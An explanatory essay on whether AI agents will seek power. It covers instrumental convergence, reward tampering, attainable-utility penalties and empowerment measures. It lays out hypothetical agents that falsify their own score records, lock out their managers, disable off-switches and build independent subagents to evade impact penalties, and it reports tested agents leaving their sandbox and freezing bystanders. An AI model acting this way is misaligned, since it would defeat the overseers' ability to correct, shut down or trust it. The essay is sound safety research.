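Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much she might value an option is proportional to √(Σp²), where the *p*'s are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This expression equals 1 for an option whose outcome is certain and 1/2 for one with four equally likely outcomes. An option with a wider spread is more often both the best and the worst available.

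In many decisions the agent also leans towards keeping its current desires, because with different desires it might later choose something it now likes less. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a related part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. This agrees with the result at the fork, where three of the four complete plans Sia could pick at the outset start by going right. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival or power, and offers Russian roulette as a counterexample. In each round Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds and she is equally likely to favour any plan.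 She can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never, which makes eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. She will therefore probably risk her life, because that branch contains more choices.

The biases can also conflict. A plan for gaining power may belong to a large family of similar plans, which makes Sia more likely to choose one of them, but such plans often have less predictable results, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. When a reader of an early draft raised such a case, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

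Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but trying to become one would take time and probably fail, so he does not try. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring technology and resources would delay the delivery. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

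### How far the replies succeed

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's results depend on knowing nothing about the agent's goals, though they are sympathetic to the general view that agents may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They note that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals. But developers know something about the agents they train, and that knowledge could make the prediction more or less worrying. Training on a task may produce an agent that cares about the task or, if Christiano is right, one that does it well in order to gain influence.

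*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may not predict much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, the maintenance agent might have to choose between ten more servers and the trust of the head of IT, and which gives it more power depends on its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because an agent with that much power could do whatever its other options would have allowed.

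Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid random goals altogether by starting from the fact that people can cancel an agent's goal. Suppose there is a 2% chance that they will, and that the agent achieves its goal fully if they don't and achieves nothing if they do. Halving that chance raises its expected achievement from 98% to 99%, whatever the goal is. Even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare might gain from making its overseers less likely to intervene, since it could do so without killing anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable to them.

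This reply avoids Gallow's assumption but does not answer Thorstad's question about how far the agent would go. In the example, the agent gains one percentage point, so it has no reason to take any action that would lose it more than that. Clark concedes that one cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. His argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent unsure of its goal may welcome an override as evidence that it has made a mistake.

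In later work, Turner is cautious about the same gap. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems beyond perfectly optimal agents to a broad class of decision rules. They then suggested, as what Thorstad quotes them calling "some speculation", that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent and that most of these goals would lead it to seek power. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar go a step further towards trained agents. By Clark's account, they argue that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned some goal compatible with its training. Their argument is also formal rather than experimental, and it assumes that the agent has learned such a goal.

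So the theorems offer little evidence about how much power a trained agent would seek. But Thorstad and Gallow are discussing agents that seek power as a means to something else. An agent that earns points for holding influence, like the one in the three-state example, seeks it for the points, whether or not influence is useful for most goals.

### Whether a falsified record would satisfy an agent

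The self-limiting argument applies to that kind of agent as well. Suppose the maintenance agent discovers that it can edit the register that managers use to score it. It can now give itself full marks without enrolling any servers, so it has no further use for the network. The agent is then useless to the company but not dangerous. Known cases of agents exploiting their rewards seem consistent with this argument. Neither the boat-racing program nor the agent stuck on its ladder in Montezuma's Revenge harmed anyone.

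Dreamland is similar to this argument, because an agent that settles there is also content with something harmless. But Dreamland is safe because, by stipulation, nobody can enter it and take away the agent's reward, whereas the managers can correct a register. The game-playing agents also could not interfere with the people running the game, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about agents that could.

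The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this reply in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains the set-up in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions change the reward. Until someone interferes with the camera, the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: the reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent could find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If that raises its reward, it has learned that it can get the maximum reward without improving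 the world.

It then has to keep the card in place, and control would help it do that. Suppose the maintenance agent's falsified register earns it one point a day, the maximum. Each day there is a 1% chance that the managers notice and correct the register for good, after which it earns nothing. It can expect 100 points in total. If locking the managers out reduced the daily chance to 0.1%, it could expect 1,000. Even if a failed attempt would end its reward immediately, the attempt is worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of success.

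The result is very different if the agent cares only about the next 30 days. It can expect about 26 points if it leaves the managers alone and about 29.6 if it locks them out. Trying to lock them out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 88%. An agent that is satisfied once its score is high enough, and doesn't care about making it more secure, would not try.

An agent that does keep trying to make its reward more secure may never have a reason to stop, because some chance of interruption always remains and more resources could reduce it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude, under two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

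The paper's argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead, seriously considers that its reward comes from the camera, has no strong prior belief that it comes from the box, and loses little by testing the difference. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog summary of the paper, adds that the agent's actions must be varied enough for interference to be possible, and that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win. According to the blog, an AI with only restricted actions may not be able to interfere, but internet access could open up many complex ones. The assumption about winning is easier to doubt, because people designed the network, can disconnect it and can use other AI systems to watch the agent, so its opponent may not be much weaker.

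Other designs would avoid some of these conditions. The Hear This Idea interview covers agents that look only a short way ahead, agents that avoid risks, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer a goal from people's behaviour instead of receiving a reward. The short-sighted agent is an extreme version of the one with the 30-day horizon. It is probably safer, but less useful for a project that takes a year.

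A more basic criticism, also discussed in the interview, is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. They may instead care about something that correlated with high reward in training, as in Carlsmith's comparison with evolution. Such an agent might ignore the camera even if it knew exactly how the camera worked. If this criticism is right, the argument of Cohen and his colleagues no longer applies. Neither does the self-limiting argument, since an agent that does not care about its score will not be satisfied by a false one. Such an agent could still care about influence.

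### Observations that would favour either side

Researchers could test the counting argument by offering trained agents different versions of shutdown, some with a single outcome and some with many harmless ones. If the agents avoided all the versions equally often, counting states would be a poor way to predict how trained agents behave. This would support Thorstad's criticism of the theorems, though agents that avoided every version would still be a concern. The sceptics would have more direct support if capable agents regularly turned down control that would help with their task but harm other people, especially when the agents had reason to believe nobody was watching.

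If the self-limiting argument is right, an agent with full marks on a falsified record will leave the people who could correct it alone. A fair test needs an agent that knows they might correct the record and can stop them. Changing their permissions, deleting logs or making hidden copies of the record would all count against the argument. It would also count against the argument if the agent did these things more often the longer it could collect its reward, as the calculation above predicts. The SysAdmin experiment cannot settle this, because Azarm and colleagues tested whether models take access that a task does not need, rather than whether they defend a false record.

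## The view that an agent's own power can be measured and limited

Designers could discourage agents from seeking power without first settling how often agents do so. They could measure an agent's power and deduct points whenever an action changes it, so that seizing a network would lose the agent more points than it could gain. The best-known proposal of this kind is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Alexander Turner and several co-authors developed in 2019 and 2020 for agents much simpler than today's. It did well in small test worlds. But its measure of power is itself a proxy, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could gain power that the measure misses.

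### The penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often get a reward function wrong, and fixing it later is useless if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. They can't tell the robot in advance what to protect, because they don't yet know the correct reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent preserve its ability to earn many other rewards, which could even be random. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

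In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × the average over *i* of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The designer also supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered by *i*. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for the *i*-th auxiliary reward, meaning the largest discounted total of that reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that reward. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is therefore the amount by which the action changes what the agent could achieve, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The agent never has to pursue an auxiliary reward, because the penalty depends only on how well it could.

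Suppose the company gives its maintenance agent three auxiliary rewards, and the agent could collect 10 of each if it did nothing. A routine repair raises one of these to 11, an average change of 1/3. Enrolling the login server raises them to 40, 35 and 30, an average change of 25. If the repair earns 5 points and enrolling the server earns 6, an agent without a penalty enrols the server. With a penalty of λ times the average change, it prefers the repair once λ is above about 0.04. A flat penalty of one point per system would separate the two actions less, because it treats the login server like any other machine.

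The penalty is close to a penalty on changes in POWER, the average attainable utility that Turner's theorems use, except that gains on some rewards cannot cancel losses on others. An agent can close off one possibility while opening another, and a penalty on the net change would miss this.

### What to compare an action with

"Doing nothing" can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects what the agent does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

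A designer could measure an agent's effects by comparing the world with its starting state. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the world can never return to its starting state, so an agent penalised against this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to prevent that.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids that problem but causes another. In a second test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome.

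AUP uses *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for an action and has no reason to undo it. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and people will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With the discount rate of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch at once changes attainable utility by only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it on the next. Compared with being shut down, the change is 250. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and to compare that with doing nothing throughout.

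Even this baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's effects are measured against that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Designers must also decide whether to penalise gains in ability or only losses. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, *relative reachability*, counts only losses. For each state *x*, let Reach(*s*, *x*) be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If *s* is the current state and *b* the baseline, the penalty is

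the average over all states *x* of max(Reach(*b*, *x*) − Reach(*s*, *x*), 0).

AUP reduces to roughly this if every state has its own auxiliary reward and the designer ignores gains. Ignoring gains would let an agent escape being switched off without penalty, though it seems natural because nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do what people want. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so escaping would count only as a gain.

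### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds in 2019. Each world tested for one side effect: pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In four of the worlds, the agent could finish its task without the side effect. In the off-switch world it couldn't, and the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and shut down before reaching its goal. The agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, although five were enough in one test.

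| Agent | Baseline | Changes penalised | Side effects it failed to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | None | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Full AUP | Stepwise inaction, several steps ahead | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP without a world model | Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Gains and losses | Off-switch |
| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction, several steps ahead | Losses | Off-switch |
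| AUP, inaction baseline | The agent never acts | Gains and losses | Vase |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | The agent never acts | Losses | Off-switch, vase |

The off-switch test is the most relevant to power. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues also found that the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered both losses and gains. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone in Krakovna's tests but disabled it in Turner's. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna's group tuned it separately for each test world, whereas Turner's group found that the agent left the switch alone only when the weight, λ, was above 1.

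The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which patterns of cells grow and die according to their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so the agent had to learn approximations of its attainable utilities. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network they trained to compress random views of the game into one number. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its task reward ignored.

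On an easy building task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. With more green cells, it caused 63% and earned less reward. On a task of removing red cells, it caused about three quarters of the side effects. It compared best on a task where new cells appeared at random, causing 39% of the side effects and earning 111% of the reward. An agent trained with a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects on two of the other tasks, but usually earned no reward on the random one.

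These results are evidence about side effects in small reinforcement learning agents of that period. They are only weak evidence about power, because SafeLife contains nothing like an overseer whom the agent might resist. The weight λ must also be chosen carefully. When Turner and colleagues raised it well above 0.5 in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving altogether.

### Power held by a second agent

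In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong objects that AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent can avoid the penalty by giving power to something else.

In his gridworld, a robot gets its task reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward comes the first time any robot steps on a red button. The robot's attainable utility for the red button is γᵈ, where *d* is the number of turns it needs to get there and γ is the discount rate. It starts eight squares away, so if γ is 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.43 at the start. At one square away it would be 0.9, so standing next to the red button would incur a penalty of 0.47 before weighting. A short corridor to the blue button runs close to the red one, and a long corridor stays farther from it. If λ is high, the robot takes the long corridor.

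But the robot can also assemble a second robot, a *subagent*, from three nearby parts. The subagent walks down the short corridor and presses the blue button. Even when the subagent is right beside the red button, the first robot is still eight squares away from that button and cannot get it pressed any sooner than before, so the first robot receives no penalty.

This works only if the first robot gives up control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the first robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would count that ability. The maintenance agent could use the same method by writing a second program that holds the administrator passwords, does the repairs and ignores the first agent's instructions. The first agent's attainable utilities could stay the same while the second program ran the network. The managers would then face the adversarial form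 of Goodhart's law, because the agent gains by defeating their measure.

The first robot can also build the subagent without a penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, it programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction, before attaching the subagent's legs. Throughout construction, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before. Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of the game. Its action always matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

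Looking several steps ahead does not necessarily help. If the designer predicts the future by assuming that the robot follows a particular policy, the robot can program the subagent to behave well while the robot follows that policy and to act without restriction otherwise. This workaround fails when the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the subagent cannot tell the predicted case from the real one. Armstrong argues that the comparison then amounts to the inaction baseline, which still places some restrictions on the subagent. The rule now forbids pressing the red button but not being able to press it. For instance, the subagent cannot head for the button itself, because the first robot could then get it pressed simply by waiting.

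### Why penalties on losses survive

A penalty that counts only losses of ability gives a different result, at least under the inaction baseline. Suppose the subagent has no legs and the first robot must give up its own legs. If the subagent is independent, the first robot can no longer get the red button pressed when it chooses, and it is penalised for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by making the subagent obedient, but then it has kept the ability the penalty was supposed to preserve. Armstrong concludes that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. He therefore thinks his argument damages the purpose of AUP much more than the purpose of relative reachability.

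This result does little to help limit power. Relative reachability holds up because it never restricted gains, and the gridworld agent that used it disabled its off-switch. The result also depends on the baseline. Under stepwise inaction, once the first robot has built the subagent, it can do nothing forever and incur no penalty for losses either.

Armstrong acknowledges that a real agent would face many more constraints, especially with a large set of auxiliary rewards. But a more capable agent would also have more ways to satisfy them, and it would only have to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. The loophole also doesn't require a second machine. A robot that removes its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn towards the button. The loophole exists because AUP defines power by the agent's future options, which the agent can itself restrict.

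One apparent solution is to penalise any increase in how well any agent could achieve the auxiliary goal. But AUP's formula does not distinguish a subagent from a person. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that removing the comparison with inaction would have a similar effect, and that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at achieving that goal.

### Turner's revision

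Turner replied in 2020 by replacing the separate auxiliary rewards with the task reward, R. He conceded that with separate rewards, an agent could keep its measured ability constant while becoming far more able to do its task. If the auxiliary reward is survival, for example, the agent could build a machine that holds it back whenever it tries to maximise survival and leaves it alone otherwise. Turner reasoned that using R would solve this problem because an agent gains power in order to earn more R, and becoming better able to earn R would raise the ability being measured.

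The agent actually maximises R_AUP, though, so one might worry that its ability to earn R_AUP could rise while its ability to earn R stayed low. Turner ruled this out with an inequality. R_AUP is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so no policy can earn more by R_AUP than it earns by R. The same must hold for the best policies. If V_R(s) is the most R the agent could earn from state *s* onwards, and V_AUP(s) the most R_AUP, then

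V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) for every state *s*.

Holding down the left side therefore also limits the right.

He made three further changes. The revised penalty ignores the reward the agent earns at the current step, since otherwise the agent would pay for doing its job. It counts only gains, so the agent can choose a cautious plan without paying for the opportunities it gives up. And Turner rescaled it, because he expected the last gains in ability to be the most dangerous: an agent might go from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being useful to its designers, but going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. The penalty becomes

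λ × max(E[V_R after *a*] − E[V_R after ∅], 0) ÷ (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)),

where E is an expected value and the denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier version without a world model did so up to λ = 1.

The inequality is sound, but it only limits V_AUP to at most V_R, which may already be high. Turner thought that even a superintelligent system confined to a box would have an attainable utility close to its maximum. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, noted that the design is safe only if it is safe for the agent to gain as much reward as it can in a single step, because the penalty no longer covers that.

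The subagent problem also persists in a new form. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent on Monday or, if it pauses for a day, on Tuesday. It programs the subagent to wait a day if finished on Monday and to start immediately if finished on Tuesday. Either way, the subagent begins earning R on Tuesday. Continuing to build therefore gives the agent no measurable advantage over pausing, so the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the first agent does nothing and still incurs no penalty. Armstrong argued to Turner that this case shows the agent can still evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, and Turner largely agreed. Turner expected a better design to fix the problem, as had happened with earlier objections, but admitted that none of his other changes had fixed this one.

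Choosing λ, the weight on the penalty, also remains difficult. Turner suggested starting with a very large value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This avoids catastrophe only if catastrophic plans incur a much larger penalty, perhaps ten times larger, than the most far-reaching plan people would want. He has since rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. If he is right, an agent trained with a penalty on power may not have avoiding power as a goal, even if the penalty measures power perfectly.

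### Estimates for language-model agents

AUP requires the best attainable value of every auxiliary reward, which nobody can calculate for a language model browsing the web. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to such agents by replacing these values with overseers' scores, which need not measure power. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, try to estimate power from records of what agents did. They use a form of empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions determine its future situation.

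Their quantity is the average, over the states an agent visits, of

log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) ÷ P(later state | current state)].

The ratio is large if the agent's action makes it much easier to predict what happens later. The program, EELMA, has no direct access to the states and has to work from text, which may describe the same state in many different ways. It converts each observation and action into a list of numbers and learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys, once given the action and once without it. The estimate is the difference between the two scores.

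Song and colleagues could compute the true values in two text-based puzzles, and the estimates ranked situations similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Rewording the observations did little harm to accuracy in a grid puzzle. The evidence is mixed for the Tower of Hanoi. One test found small errors, but in another the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

They then tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on simulated websites. These models were already old when the paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. In three of the four kinds of website, agents with higher estimates earned more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, the estimates were not related to reward, and across all the sites together the correlation was only 0.39.

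The experiment closest to power-seeking required an agent to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in as an administrator. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference is clear, even though nobody had told the program that logging in mattered. But true empowerment is never negative, so the second average is off by at least 0.094 bits, which is large relative to the signal. The agents also needed to log in to do their tasks, so the experiment tested whether the measure detects access, not whether it detects access an agent should not have.

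In other tests, the estimate rose without a matching increase in useful control. Qwen left the test environment in about 40% of its runs on the simulated Reddit, often for the real Reddit. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimate was comparable to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher estimates because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so an agent that gains power mainly by persuading people could score low.

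Song and colleagues did not train these agents to maximise the estimate. They leave that to future work and warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the metric. An agent rewarded for a high estimate could presumably learn to produce error messages too.

If the estimate were used as a penalty, an agent could lower its penalty by seizing control more consistently. Even a perfect estimate would not prevent this, because the problem follows from the formula. Suppose an agent takes administrator rights every time it sees the login page. Knowing its action then adds nothing to what can be predicted from the page alone, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. An agent that tossed a coin between logging in and leaving could score one bit on the same page. GPT-4o's successful logins may have stood out partly because it typed about as many wrong passwords as right ones. Anyone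 training agents against such a measure would need a separate record of what the agents can reach, such as the permissions they hold, to find out whether their power had fallen along with the score.

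## The view that AI should be set to increase human power

A penalty on an agent's own power can fail if the agent passes that power to another program, as Armstrong's robot did, and even a perfect penalty would not make the agent useful. Some researchers propose instead scoring the AI on how much power people have and letting it raise that score. A maintenance agent that locked the staff out of the network would then lose points, because the staff could do less. This approach would not require anyone to specify what the staff want to do, but it would require a measure that rises only when people really can do more, and a rule for weighing one person's power against another's.

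### Empowerment

Most of this work builds on *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness by how much an agent's actions can change what it later perceives.

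Let A be the agent's action and S′ the state some time later. Write H(S′) for an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) for the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns the action. The difference between them is the *mutual information* between action and state. Empowerment is the largest value it can take, over all the ways of deciding how often to choose each action:

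E = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

Someone who can reach any of eight states at will has 3 bits. If she picks each state equally often, the observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about which state she will reach, since 2³ = 8, and has none left after learning her action. If every action leads to the same state, she has 0 bits, because there is no uncertainty to begin with. She also has 0 bits if every action leads to one of the eight states at random, because her choice of action doesn't affect the outcome and learning it tells the observer nothing.

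The estimate that Song and colleagues used for language models depends on what an agent actually does, so an agent that logs in every time scores zero. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call this estimate *effective* empowerment and the maximum *potential* empowerment. Potential empowerment counts what an agent could do, but it is harder to compute because it requires searching over ways of acting.

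Salge and colleagues present empowerment as independent of any task, so that the same calculation applies to money in a bank account and to the sugar around a bacterium. In practice, someone still has to choose which things the measure covers. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek out states of high potential empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. The agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without being rewarded for either. But the researchers had counted only control over the agent's inventory. Otherwise, an agent can get a high score by changing things that do not matter. Counting control over health would also have been a mistake, because it would reward an agent for being able to worsen its health as well as improve it.

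An AI that raises a person's empowerment could exploit the same weakness. Each independent switch the person can turn on or off adds one bit of empowerment, whether it controls a ventilator or a lamp in an empty room.

### Assistance without knowing the goal

An assistant that tries to advance a person's goal has to know the goal, which it can't reliably infer from her choices. In the three-state example, the agent learned from sensible choices to value a means above its end. An assistant that instead raises the person's empowerment only has to know what she could do. If she is behind a locked door, unlocking it helps with nearly anything she might want on the other side.

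Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant of this kind in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues followed in 2024. Both groups approximated empowerment. Du's group used the variance of the end states that random actions reach. This is a reasonable substitute when chance doesn't affect outcomes, but when it does, someone sent at random to one of eight states can have as high a variance as someone who can choose among them. Myers's group trained a network to distinguish real outcomes from decoys, much as Song and colleagues did.

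Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, also describe a third approach, by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, which counts the choices open to another agent and requires knowing only which states that agent can reach. They point out that researchers in this area mostly study an assistant alone with one simulated person. Real assistants work among other people who have their own goals. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to meet.

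### Disempowering a bystander

Yang and colleagues study an assistant that helps a *user* while a third party, the *bystander*, pursues a separate goal nearby. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, and call the total J. The bystander disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is then

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant).

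If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

This can detect losses that relative reachability would miss. If someone else decides when a door opens, the room behind it is still reachable, but the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether the bystander gets in.

Their main theorem, Theorem 4.3, is about actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Suppose that closing a corridor is such an action and costs the bystander 0.2 bits each time. If the trained assistant closes it ten times more often than the random one would, the bystander loses 2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does differently gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off. In general, the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

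ηδ > ε,

where η is how much more often it picks such actions, δ is the least that each one costs the bystander, and ε is the most that the bystander can gain from all the other differences. Since ε covers everything else by definition, the theorem is closer to bookkeeping than to a prediction. It does make clear that the damage depends on how often the assistant makes these trades, not just on how many the surroundings offer.

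Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid to find out how often trained assistants disempower a bystander. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square and earn a point on arrival, and the goal then reappears elsewhere. The assistant moves boxes. The researchers tested four levels of assistant ability, with 100 layouts for each. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

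| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Occupy a square and push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Occupy a square and push or pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box without occupying a square | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did worse at every level. The difference could easily be chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. With the more capable assistants, one that worked on the user's actual goal interfered more with everyone else than one that gave the user as many options as possible. This matters for the choice between the two approaches because one might expect the opposite.

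The rates near 50% are hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant whose effects on the bystander were random would therefore disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. The figures of 27% and 96% are far enough from half to be informative.

An assistant that infers the user's goal benefits from freezing the bystander, because the bystander can get in the user's way and the assistant loses nothing by stopping it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. In one layout they examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. The assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to freeze the bystander, because its score comes from simulations in which the bystander moves at random anyway.

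That explanation is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the low rate of 27% may be due more to the simulation than to any merit of empowerment. In the simulations, the person whose empowerment is being measured makes one chosen move, and then everyone moves at random until the third step. If a better simulation predicted where the bystander was really going, the assistant could work out when the bystander was about to block the user, and freezing might then be worthwhile.

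Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there because the user's goal never appears in that corner. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering it. It would not if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. In other cases, the assistant actively interferes. Under the empowerment objective, but not under goal inference, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

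The layouts are also not typical of shared spaces, because the program that generates them always starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap it, so that the assistant has something to do. The rates show that both kinds of assistant can harm bystanders without anyone intending it, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 other layouts, where the user and the bystander each had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 layouts, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often.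 The sum gave both equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should favour.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in 2025, tries to answer that question as well as to improve the measure. It replaces empowerment with a count of the goals that each person could reach. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The AI does not try to find out which goals people actually have. It considers a wide range of possible ones and estimates, for each goal *g*, the probability V(g) that the person would succeed if they had it. Their power is

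W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1, usually 2.

The following table compares W, at ζ = 2, with empowerment.

| The person's situation | Empowerment, in bits | W, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach any of eight states at will | 3 | 3 |
| Ends up in the same state whatever they do | 0 | 0 |
| Can choose either of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
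| Can choose either of two coin tosses, with four outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
| Ends up in one of eight states at random | 0 | −3 |
| Has 19 options and picks the intended one 53% of the time | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Has 1,000 options and picks the intended one 2% of the time | 10 | −1.4 |

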